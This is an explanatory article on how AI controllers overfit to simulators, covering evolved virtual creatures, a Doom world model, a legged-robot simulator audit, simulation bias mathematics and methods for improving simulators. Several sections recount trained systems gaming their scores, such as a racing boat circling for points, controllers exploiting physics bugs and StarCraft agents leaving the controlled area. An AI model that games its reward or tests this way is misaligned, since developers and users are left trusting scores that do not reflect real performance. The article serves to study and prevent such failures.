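# Overfitting to simulators, and how virtual test environments are guarded and maintained

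## What simulators are used for, and what it means to overfit to one

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real world by computing the results of a system's actions. Engineers use simulators to train and test AI systems that drive cars, move robots or operate software. Every simulator is an approximation, and a system overfits to one when it improves its score by relying on features of the simulator that the real task does not share.

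The problem was already visible in 1994, when the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims published work on breeding virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving each creature's joints. To get swimmers, Sims's program put every creature in simulated water for a few seconds, measured its speed, kept the fastest fifth and refilled the population with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. Some of the resulting creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies.

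*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to how the simulator calculated motion. The simulator advanced time in small steps and treated velocity and force as constant within each step (the Euler method). The resulting error is small for slow movements, but for fast ones it accumulates as extra energy. For example, when a part swings on an ideal spring, each Euler step of length h multiplies its energy by 1 + (hω)², where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold in the same time. Selection kept whatever went fastest, so it favored twitching, which gained energy from this error.

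Sims's jumping creatures revealed another bug, in which the collision code threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such coarse time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them back out. The resulting vibration moved the robots across the floor.

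In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that brings a plane to a stop when it lands on an aircraft carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which scored as a perfectly gentle stop. On a real deck, the plane and pilot would have been subjected to that force.

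Some similar-looking results come from a flawed score rather than flawed physics. When Sims rewarded land creatures for average speed, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, as a real tower would. Lehman and colleagues class such cases as misspecified scoring and the twitching swimmers as "unintended debugging". A better physics engine would have prevented the twitching swimmers but not the falling towers.

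Newer training methods have the same problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, adds 26 cases from across machine learning, including simulated hide-and-seek players that repeatedly exploited bugs in their physics engine. Nobody submits the runs where nothing strange happened, so these collections show that the failure occurs but are poor evidence of how often.

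### What a virtual test environment contains

A simulator is only one part of what an engineer needs to test a system. The full virtual test environment also includes scenarios to run, models of the sensors and actors (the other people and vehicles), scoring code that decides what counts as passing, and settings. The trained system being tested, which turns observations into actions, is the controller, though research papers usually call it a policy.

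Suppose a test simulates another car cutting in on a motorway. The scenario sets the road, the weather, the other car's speed and the distance at which it cuts in. The sensor model produces the camera image or laser distance readings (lidar) that the controller would receive, and the controller sends a braking or steering command. The dynamics model calculates how the car responds, given its mass, tyres and brakes, while the actor model moves the other car. The sensor model then produces the next frame, and the cycle repeats until the scoring code records a collision or a clean pass. An error in any of these parts can change the result.

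*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies and divides the test set-ups into six components: scenario, actors, perception, localisation (the car's estimate of its own position), actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. Some can be real while the rest are simulated, so a physical car can drive among virtual traffic.

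In a closed-loop test, the simulated world responds to the controller, while an open-loop test replays a recording. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a list from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compares open-loop testing to "stepping into a video replay". The recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, so if the controller brakes a little late, the replay continues unchanged and the test doesn't show what the late braking would have led to. A closed-loop test does show this, but it leaves more room for error. Every reaction of the simulated traffic is a model's prediction, which may be wrong, and the controller can steer the simulation into situations the simulator models poorly, which it can't do in a replay.

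Developers use these environments to train controllers and to judge them. In training, the controller acts, the scoring code returns a number, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the controller to raise that number. In judging, the results determine whether a version goes out on the road, wins approval or ranks above a rival. Waymo uses simulation for both, and it built a separate AI critic to score the driving because the driver would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". The critic addresses that risk but doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself. Where one simulator serves both uses, the same error can shape the controller in training and then help it pass the evaluation.

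### The reality gap and its two harms

Lambertenghi and colleagues use "reality gap" to mean the difference between a simulated execution and the corresponding real-world one. A simulator that is more benign than reality misses failures that occur in the real system, which gives its users false confidence. A simulator can also raise false alarms by reporting failures that do not reproduce in reality, which leads engineers to fix artefacts of the simulator. One simulator can do both, for example if its tyres grip too well in the wet and its pedestrians walk into parked cars. False confidence is more dangerous, partly because people are less likely to investigate a passed test than a failed one.

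*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how complete this false confidence can be. It examined neural-network simulators trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. The simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training, and controllers trained inside them hardly ever fell there. In the simulators built from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In the physics runs used as a check, the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes. The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls, so the simulators had no example to learn from. Training had also pushed the failed controllers into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a reference controller, where the accuracy check had not tested the simulators.

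A wide reality gap does not always mean bad results. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate it from the performance gap, which is the difference in one controller's results:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here π is the controller and J is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real world, and no simulator can close it entirely. The performance gap can still be small if the controller tolerates the differences or never relies on the parts of the simulator that are wrong.

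Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulation has to be accurate only in the respects that the controller uses. There is little point in modelling colour for a robot that has only sonar. Jakobi divided a simulation's features into those that model real interactions between the robot and its surroundings, and filler that is there because the program needs some value. Controllers that depend on the filler will probably fail on the real robot.

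### Two routes to overfitting

Dependence on the filler can come from the training algorithm or from people.

A training algorithm tries many behaviours and reinforces the ones that score best. A behaviour can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong in its favour, and the score doesn't show which. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls the second case simulator exploitation and treats it as inevitable that a powerful enough optimiser will find the "tiniest inaccuracies". Others call it model exploitation, a term that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces to no single origin. The best simulated score tends to overstate what the controller can achieve, by an amount that researchers call simulation optimisation bias.

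Developers can overfit to a simulator without a clever algorithm. A team runs a version, looks at the failures, changes a sensor setting or a line of planning code, and runs the same test again. After enough rounds the system passes, but the team may have learned more about the test than about driving. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) calls a version of this environment overfitting. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) often relies on public simulators, so designers can try as many settings as they like before the official test, until little about it remains uncertain. The paper's extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. A program that contains the best solution from the start will beat any program that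 has to learn. Whiteson and colleagues thought the bias was usually unintentional.

Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which adapts a system to its intended range of conditions, from overfitting, which adapts it to the evaluation at the expense of performance across that range. Specialisation is therefore not overfitting in itself. A simulator for a taxi that will only ever work in Phoenix can leave out snow, but it still needs realistic braking distances.

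Both routes differ from textbook statistical overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of a finite dataset and testing it on fresh data from the same source exposes the problem. A simulator can supply unlimited fresh data, but every run contains the same errors, so Sims's swimmers would have passed a test on a million new random starts. The controller also influences which data it sees. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* contrasts the closed, static dataset of ordinary supervised learning with the open, changing one that a system creates by acting. A flaw that appears only in rarely visited states may never show up in a random sample, but a controller that gains score from it will keep returning to those states.

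### Why developers simulate all the same

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an early warning in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992). He thought programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and movement are so hard to simulate. He also expected that researchers who did not regularly check their work on physical robots would spend much of their effort on problems that never arise in the real world. The first prediction describes false confidence, and the second describes something close to false alarms.

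The first part was too strong as a forecast, though it has held up well as a warning. Within five years, Jakobi had moved controllers from very crude simulations to real robots, and Aljalbout and colleagues list controllers that beat human champions at drone racing among the successes of training in simulation.

Researchers use simulators mainly because experiments on real robots are slow and the machines break under prolonged use. Jakobi cites an experiment that evolved a controller on a small wheeled robot just to teach it to avoid collisions. It took 100 generations at 39 minutes each, or 65 hours. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and let researchers repeat a test under the same conditions.

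For cars, danger matters at least as much. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and a software change can require new evidence. The driving would also expose other road users to the failures it was meant to find. Waymo now has that much mileage, with more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. A newcomer cannot accumulate that mileage without first putting cars on the road.

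Simulators can also produce events too rare for any fleet to record in quantity. Waymo (2026), announcing a simulator that generates camera and lidar data, gives a tornado and an elephant as examples, and reports billions of virtual miles alongside nearly 200 million real ones. Rare events are the best argument for simulation, but their simulations are hard to check, since a company whose cars have never encountered a tornado has little real data to compare with its simulated one.

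Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, does not accept such totals as proof of safety. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 肖 (2026) asked him about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis replied that simulated miles mean nothing unless companies tie them to real driving and state the weather, roads and vehicle set-up. More fundamentally, he objects that self-driving has no coverage criterion, an accepted way to show that the tests have included every kind of dangerous situation.

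Developers have four main responses to overfitting. They can make the simulator more realistic. They can vary it, so that a controller gains little from exploiting any single error. They can restrict access to the simulator used for evaluation, so that neither they nor the training algorithm can tune against it. They can also qualify the simulator as a measuring instrument and control its releases.

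Researchers disagree about how well simulated results predict real ones, whether restricting access works, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It is also unsettled how long a simulator's evidence stays valid as the simulator and the world change, and how far lessons from cars and robots apply to language-model agents, which do most of their work in software.

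## How training finds and exploits a simulator's errors

Training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether it is skill or a way of exploiting a fault in the simulator, so scores overstate real performance. Some of this overstatement comes from picking the controller with the best score, and would occur even if the simulator's errors favored no controller on average. The rest depends on how errors build up over a task and on which situations training leads the controller into.

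### Why the best simulated score is too high

Suppose a team has several controllers that each succeed 70% of the time in the real world. For each controller independently, the team's simulator is equally likely to give a success rate of 60% or 80%, so it is right on average.

With a single controller, the expected score is 70%. With two, the better score is 80% unless both errors point down, which happens one time in four, so it averages 75%. With ten, all the errors point down one time in 1,024, and the best score averages 79.98%. For k controllers, the average best score is 80 − 20/2^k percent. It rises only because the team has more chances to draw a lucky error, not because it has found a better controller.

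If the controllers differ in quality, the team may also pick the wrong one. Suppose controller A really succeeds 70% of the time and controller B 62%, with the same errors of 10 points. One time in four, A scores 60% and B scores 72%, so the team ships B. Over all four combinations of errors, the winning score averages 73%, but the winner's real success rate averages 68%, which is lower than the 70% the team would get by always shipping A.

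Those 3 points are the simulation optimisation bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

b = E_ξ[ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max_θ E_ξ[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

Here θ is the set of numbers that define a controller, such as the weights of its neural network, and ξ is the set of physical settings in the simulator, such as masses, friction and delays. Nobody knows these settings exactly, so the method treats them as random draws. J(θ, ξ) is the expected total reward of controller θ under settings ξ, and Ĵ_n(θ) is the average of that reward over n simulators with separately drawn settings. E_ξ means the average over all possible draws. The left-hand term is the reward a developer sees, on average, after drawing n simulators and finding the controller that does best in them. The right-hand term is the highest average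 reward that any single controller can achieve across the whole range of settings.

The bias can't be negative because of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

The same result follows without the theorem. In every draw, the top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best controller. That controller's scores average to its true value, because the errors average to zero, so the top score must average at least that much. The average top score equals that true value only if the truly best controller comes top, or ties for top, in every draw.

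The result applies when the simulator's settings are uncertain and the real world is one more draw from the same range. It doesn't cover physics that the simulator leaves out. Errors from missing physics need not average to zero, so the best score can be much too high, or too low if the simulator is harsher than reality.

The worked example assumes independent errors, while a real simulator's errors often affect many controllers at once. This can make the example overstate the problem, because if an error raises every controller's score by the same amount, picking the best adds no further bias and the ranking is still right. The harmful errors are those that favour some behaviours over others. The example understates the problem in two other ways. A training algorithm adjusts a controller thousands of times, so it can move towards a harmful error gradually rather than having to find it by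 luck. The example also limits every error to 10 points, but a simulator's errors can be much larger in states that nobody has measured.

Muratore and colleagues tested the practical effect on two laboratory machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Controllers trained in one simulator with the manufacturer's settings solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Selection bias may not be the whole explanation, since a controller can also fail because it was tuned to a wrong friction value. Averaging over more simulators shrinks the bias, and the team used an estimate of the remaining gap to decide when to stop training. The same bias arises when people do the selecting, for example by trying version after version against one hidden test.

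### How small errors add up over a long task

A controller takes hundreds of steps in a simulator, and each one starts from the state that the simulator predicted for the step before. A wrong prediction therefore affects everything after it. The standard result about this is the simulation lemma, which dates from 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a simulator and a real world that share the same states and actions, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

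|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

V is the total reward a controller can expect in the real world, and V̂ is the same total in the simulator. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. If the simulator assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong states, ε_T is 0.002, because the sum counts both the states that get too much and those that get too little.

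Reward errors add up, so their effect grows in proportion to the length of the task. The effect of errors about the next state grows with the square of the length, because a longer task gives the simulation more chances to enter a wrong state, and each time it does, more of the remaining reward can be wrong. With ε_T = 0.002 and no reward error, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, where about ten times as many steps matter, the bound is 999 out of a possible 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

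Lobel and Parr found that this overstates the worst case, because the old proof counts new errors in runs that have already gone wrong. They instead track how much the simulator's probability distribution still overlaps with the world's after each step. Their bound gives 9.0 and 500 for the same two cases, and no tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions.

A variant of their example shows how the worst case can arise. In the simulator, a robot walks forever and earns a reward of 1 per step. The real robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the total discounted reward is 1,000 in the simulator and about 500 in reality, even though the simulator has a 99.9% chance of being right about each step.

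Lobel and Parr show that when developers choose a controller inside the simulator, its real result can fall short of the best possible one by up to twice the bound. This can happen because the simulator can underrate the best controller and overrate a worse one, as it did with A and B.

These bounds describe the worst case. In many tasks, an error may never grow because the controller corrects for it. If the simulator puts a car slightly too far to the left, for example, the controller steers back. The bigger problem is that the bounds assume ε_T holds in every state and for every action, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes is hard to achieve or to check in practice. Developers measure a learned simulator's error on data that some earlier controller collected, so the result is a poor guide to the error in states that controller never reached.

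The survey also gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error on such data. This version adds a term that grows with the difference between the new controller and the one that collected the data. Training increases that difference, so the guarantee weakens as training proceeds.

A third version, in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), averages the error over the states that the controller visits inside the simulator. This average depends on the controller as well as the simulator. Training can raise it by steering the controller into badly modelled states, and will tend to do so if those states yield high rewards.

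High average accuracy does little to stop training from exploiting a simulator's errors. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a controller can learn to visit repeatedly.

### A controller trained in a dream

*World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a clear case of a controller exploiting such errors. The paper uses a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

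The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which had a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, based on the current numbers and the player's action. Running on its own predictions, this second network served as a simulator of the game, which the researchers called a dream. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm trained it entirely inside the dream.

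In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The simulator was only approximate and didn't even keep the number of monsters right, and the controller had reached situations unlike those in the random recordings. The controller also received the simulator's internal memory as an input, as if a player could read the game engine's variables, which made such tricks easier to find.

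The dream had an adjustable amount of randomness, called the temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five settings and then tested each in the real game, with these average scores:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with near-perfect dream scores did slightly worse there than chance. At the lowest temperature the simulator was broken, because the dream monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum without learning a trick, so training had nothing to learn from. The vanishing fireballs were a different fault, because they vanished only if the controller moved in a particular way.

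At a setting of 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the controller did better in reality than in training. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing in the real game. A team with only dream scores would have chosen 0.10. The figure of 1,092 is also the best of five, so selection bias probably inflates it slightly.

### A four-legged robot that fell every time

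Developers can easily try a controller in the real game, but a failed trial on a robot can break the machine, so robot developers rely much more on checks of the simulator itself. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026), Joyjeet Singh tested how far such checks can be trusted. Singh examined the Robotic World Model, a published neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. It describes the robot with 45 numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and torques, and 50 times a second it predicts how they will change in response to commands to the 12 joints.

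Singh rebuilt this simulator and trained copies on the only recording its developers had released, 200 seconds of simulated trotting. Some copies learned to predict one step ahead, always from the true state. Others learned by running for eight steps on their own predictions. The first group's error was 10% lower than the second's after one step, but twice as high after 100 steps, or two seconds, and five times as high after 368 steps. Over two seconds, on a walk of 1.5 metres, the first group misplaced the robot by 0.84 metres on average, and the second by 0.51 metres. The first group's training had never included its own errors as input, and small errors grew in its predictions instead of dying out.

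Singh then trained controllers in three rebuilt simulators and in the one the developers released. As described earlier, the controllers from the rebuilt simulators almost never fell in training but fell in all 80 episodes of a physics check. Their average training rewards were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. The controller from the released simulator earned only 2.07 but fell in just 10% of its physics-check episodes, so choosing by training reward would have meant rejecting the only controller that usually stayed upright.

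The check used another simulator, a conventional physics model that Singh built by hand in the MuJoCo engine. Nobody ran these controllers on a robot. The physics model is not an exact substitute for a robot, since it drifts away from the recording within two seconds. But a controller can walk in it, and the developers' own finished controller fell there in only 1 of 80 episodes.

Singh found several reasons for the failures. The recording contained no falls for the simulators to learn from, so they rarely predicted one. Even when Singh supplied the true lead-up to a fall in the physics model, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The controllers had also strayed much further from the recorded data than the one trained in the released simulator, which strayed only 1.9 times as far as the developers' controller. Finally, the recording covered few instructions. It contained 21 stretches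 of walking at a set speed and turning rate, and only 12.8% of the speeds and turns that the controllers practised were close to any of them.

Singh worked out these reasons afterwards, without changing one factor at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. Failure to predict falls can't be the whole explanation, because the released simulator also missed all eight falls on which Singh tested it, yet its controller did far better. This failure probably becomes harmful once training has taken the controller into states where falls are likely.

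Singh made one attempt to solve the problem with more data, and it failed. Singh trained new simulators on up to 6 million steps from the physics model, and one of them predicted this physics better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the developers' controller fell in 39% of episodes inside the new simulator, whereas it never fell inside the released one. Singh traced the falls partly to mistakes in the training set-up, including far too few passes over the data, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained simulator would do with 6 million steps.

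In a follow-up experiment that is harder to explain away, Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting both one and eight steps ahead, but controllers trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The three most accurate copies on either measure were all among those 13. Running the developers' controller in each copy and measuring how well it still followed its instructions ranked the copies much better than accuracy did. That test needs a controller that already works, and it may mostly measure how much a copy differs from the original. All the copies also come from one simulator of one robot with one gait.

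### A wrong model and a wrong reward

The vanishing fireballs and the falling robots came from a wrong model of the world. Sims's toppling towers came from a wrong reward, so a better simulator would not have prevented them. Dharna and colleagues treat both as kinds of reward hacking, getting reward in an effective but unintended way, and distinguish cases where the scoring is at fault from those where the environment is.

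The boat-racing game CoastRunners ran exactly as its makers had programmed it, but its scoring was bad. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained a controller to earn those points. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored 20% more than human players.

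Training can exploit a flawed score even when there is no simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit, hoping for one that would generate a steady 25 kHz signal. The scoring code evaluated each signal over two milliseconds. One circuit with a near-perfect score turned out to be a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers that happened to look stable for that long. The score did not describe what the researchers wanted, and a perfect simulator would not have fixed that because it would only have reproduced the real world.

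Running the same behaviour in the real system and scoring it the same way tells the two faults apart. The model was wrong if the score collapses, as it did for the controllers trained in the dreams with the least randomness. If the score holds up but the behaviour is still useless, the reward was wrong. The simulation lemma covers only the first fault. Its reward error, ε_R, is the difference between the simulator's reward and the real system's reward. When both use the same bad scoring rule, ε_R is zero, and a boat circling in a lagoon has no performance gap.

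The distinction between a scoring fault and a fault in the environment is not always clear. Dharna and colleagues describe two exploits in a set of combat exercises based on the game StarCraft II. In one, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, some of which had shields that grow back. The controllers exploited this scoring fault by letting the shields recover and then shooting them down again. In the other, the controllers ran outside the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in computer player took over and won the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as a fault in the environment because the designers fixed it by changing the boundary. It would have counted as a scoring fault if the designers had instead deducted points for leaving the area.

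Both kinds of fault also appeared in the robot audit. Singh had trained controllers in eight compressed copies of the released simulator, and the controllers trained in the two most damaged copies learned to stand still. The physics check at first scored controllers with the reward from training, which gives standing still a fairly high score, so these two copies ranked third and fourth out of nine simulators. Better physics would not have corrected that ranking, because the controllers did stay upright. Singh instead changed the score so that standing still scores 0.069 and the developers' controller scores 0.942.

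## First and second responses: a more faithful simulator, or a more varied one

A better simulator cannot fix a bad scoring rule, but many failures come from inaccurate physics. Developers can correct the physics or vary it from run to run, and most robot projects do both. Aljalbout and colleagues advise developers to narrow the reality gap as far as they can, train controllers that tolerate the remaining gap, test on the real machine, then adjust the simulator and train again. Correcting the physics and varying it rest on different arguments and fail in different ways.

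### Correcting the simulator

A controller can exploit a simulator's false physics only in the situations it reaches, so errors elsewhere don't affect it. People who favour fidelity therefore want to predict which situations the controller will reach, including unusual ones that training may lead it into, and to get the physics right in those rather than copy the whole world perfectly.

The usual first step is system identification, which means choosing the simulator's settings to match recordings of the real machine. Engineers send the machine a series of commands and record how it moves. They then replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust its masses, friction and delays until the two motions agree as closely as possible. A common measure of the disagreement is

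E(ξ) = (1/T) Σ_t ‖s_t^sim(ξ) − s_t^real‖²

Here ξ is the set of settings, T is the number of time steps, and s_t is the state at step t, such as the angles and speeds of the joints. The best settings minimize E.

A simulator can fit the recordings well and still have the wrong settings. In the simplest model of a joint, acceleration is torque divided by inertia. Doubling both leaves the acceleration unchanged, so you can't tell from a recording of a freely swinging leg whether the leg is light with a weak motor or heavy with a strong one. But if the robot carries a load with the same inertia as the light leg, the simulator with the heavy leg predicts a third more acceleration than the one with the light leg. Engineers avoid this problem by recording varied movements, and many repeat the identification after each round of real tests.

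System identification also can't fix equations that are wrong. Most simulators model a motor as delivering the requested torque instantly, but real motors lag, their gears have play, and filters in the manufacturer's firmware alter the commands. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues addressed this in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), using an earlier version of the four-legged robot in Singh's audit. They recorded its joints for less than four minutes and trained a small neural network to predict each motor's torque from the recent history of the joint's speed and position error. They used the network to simulate the motors and ordinary physics equations for the rest of the robot. Controllers trained in this hybrid simulator worked on the real robot without further training.

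A network can also learn only what the equations miss. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a network for fast drones that adds forces and torques to a standard model of the propellers. Another approach changes the commands before they enter the simulator, so that the simulated robot ends up where the real one would.

A simulator for driving has to produce camera and lidar data as well as motion. Artists used to model the scenes by hand, but developers can now rebuild them from driving logs. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. It represents a street as many small, partly transparent discs, and an algorithm adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Engineers can then move the camera, remove a car or add another.

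A log usually contains a single pass along the road, so to find out whether a car would swerve instead of braking, the simulator has to render views from places where no camera has been. Zeng and colleagues measured image quality in decibels, on a scale where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. Images along recorded paths scored 26.8. On three roads for which they also had recordings from other lanes, images from one lane over scored 18.1 and images from two lanes over scored 16.5. A generative image model raised these scores to 20.6 and 20.2, but it took about 18 seconds per frame. Extending the reconstruction with the model's images kept most of the gain, and the extended version ran at 27 frames a second. The added scenery is still a guess, so a controller that swerves is tested partly on invented surroundings.

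The team also checked how far the simulated car strayed from the real one's path. In clips where another vehicle cut in, which averaged 180 metres of driving, the median sideways drift with simulated images was 0.29 metres, and in a tenth of the clips it was about a metre or more. The median was 0.02 metres when the driving software received the real car's perception results instead. Zeng and colleagues consider the difference small relative to the distance driven, but it is a large share of a lane 3.5 metres wide.

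Finally, a neural network can learn the entire simulator from recordings, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of Doom. This can capture effects that nobody knows how to write as equations, but only in situations the recordings cover, as Singh's falling robots showed.

### Collecting data where the simulator is wrong

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* turns the argument for fidelity into a procedure. It starts from a game between two players. One chooses a simulator, and the other responds with the controller whose simulated reward differs most from its real reward. The best simulator leaves the second player with the smallest difference:

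min_M̂ max_π |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

M is the real environment, M̂ is the simulator, and V_π is the total reward that controller π can expect in each.

Under this objective, a simulator that predicts less accurately may be better. For example, a robot might be in a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the camera image badly, but it still gets every controller's reward right if the static is irrelevant to the task. Ordinary training minimises average prediction error, so it may devote much of a small network's capacity to the static.

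Nobody can search through every possible controller, so the method uses a substitute:

1. Fit a simulator to the data collected so far.
2. Train a second network, called the critic, to tell real next states from simulated ones. Where it can easily tell them apart, the simulator is badly wrong.
3. Collect new data from the real environment where the critic reports the largest errors. In the more realistic experiments, a separate controller learns to seek out these places, with the critic's score as its reward.
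4. Refit the simulator until the critic can no longer tell the difference, and repeat.

A theorem connects these one-step errors to results over a whole task:

largest gap ≤ γ · L · V*_err

The left side is the largest difference between simulated and real reward for any controller. V*_err is the most prediction error any controller could accumulate in the real environment. L measures how sharply expected reward can change when the state changes slightly, and γ is the discount factor. If V*_err is small, no controller can gain much by exploiting the simulator.

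The bound guarantees a small gap when the accumulated error is small, but the gap can also be small when the error is large. If the simulator can't reproduce the static, the critic will keep reporting an error there, and the robot will waste time observing the television.

The researchers illustrate the method with an agent that has to cross a flat area from left to right. A wall with one narrow gap stands in the way, and a strong wind in and around the gap pushes the agent downwards. The first data came from random movements that started all over the area. Few of them covered the gap, so the first simulator was wrong about the wind there, even though every successful route has to go through it. The critic identified the wall and the windy passage as the regions with the largest errors. The next rounds of data collection concentrated on the passage, and the final simulator predicted the downward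 push. The demonstration did not compare the method with a rival.

The larger experiments did compare the method with other simulators, which learned only from the initial data. That data was deliberately sparse in difficult regions, such as contact with the ground. On five simulated machines, ranging from a pendulum to a running robot, the method reduced prediction errors in those regions by a factor of between 1.55 and 2.2. On the pendulum, the error in the difficult regions more than halved, while the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. That trade-off is the right one if the difficult regions are the ones that matter. But much of the improvement may come simply from having more data there.

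Their other test is more convincing. Two methods each collected a million steps of experience in four standard control tasks. One used the critic to decide where to collect data, and the other used a controller that pursued the task's ordinary reward. The researchers then trained new controllers entirely inside the finished simulators. Those trained in the critic-guided simulators came close to the best possible real reward in all four tasks, while those trained in the other simulators failed in three.

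In all these tests, the "real" environment was itself a simulator, where visiting a dangerous state does no damage. In the test with five machines, the program could also start from any state. A physical robot can't do that, and sending it to the states where its simulator is least accurate may mean letting it fall over repeatedly.

### Tuning the simulator for real results

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, adjust a simulator mainly so that the controllers it produces do well in reality, even if this makes some of its settings less accurate.

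The method has two loops. The inner loop trains a controller in the simulator. The outer loop runs that controller in the real environment, measures its reward and changes the simulator's settings in the direction that should raise the reward. That direction is hard to find because the settings affect real reward only through the controller that training produces.

Let θ be the numbers that define the controller, ξ the simulator's settings, and g(θ, ξ) the slope of simulated reward as θ changes. When training has settled, no small change to the controller raises its simulated reward, so g is zero. Changing ξ makes g nonzero again, and θ has to move to bring it back to zero. The implicit function theorem gives the size of that move:

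dθ/dξ = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂ξ

Multiplying this by the effect of θ on real reward gives the direction for the outer loop. If engineers add a gram to a simulated drone that only has to hover, training will settle on one more gram of thrust.

Anand and colleagues tried the method on a quadcopter that had to hold a fixed position. The training simulator began with the quadcopter's mass set to half its true value of 33 grams. A second copy of the simulator, with the correct mass, stood in for the real world, and the controller settled in the wrong place when tested there. The outer loop adjusted the mass in the training simulator until the controllers were close to optimal, although the final mass was still wrong.

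So a simulator with a false setting can still train a good controller, but it may be useless for other purposes. An engineer who used it to work out how heavy a parcel the quadcopter could lift would start from the wrong mass. Several settings often give equally good real-world results, so as a partial remedy, Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the one that best matches the recordings.

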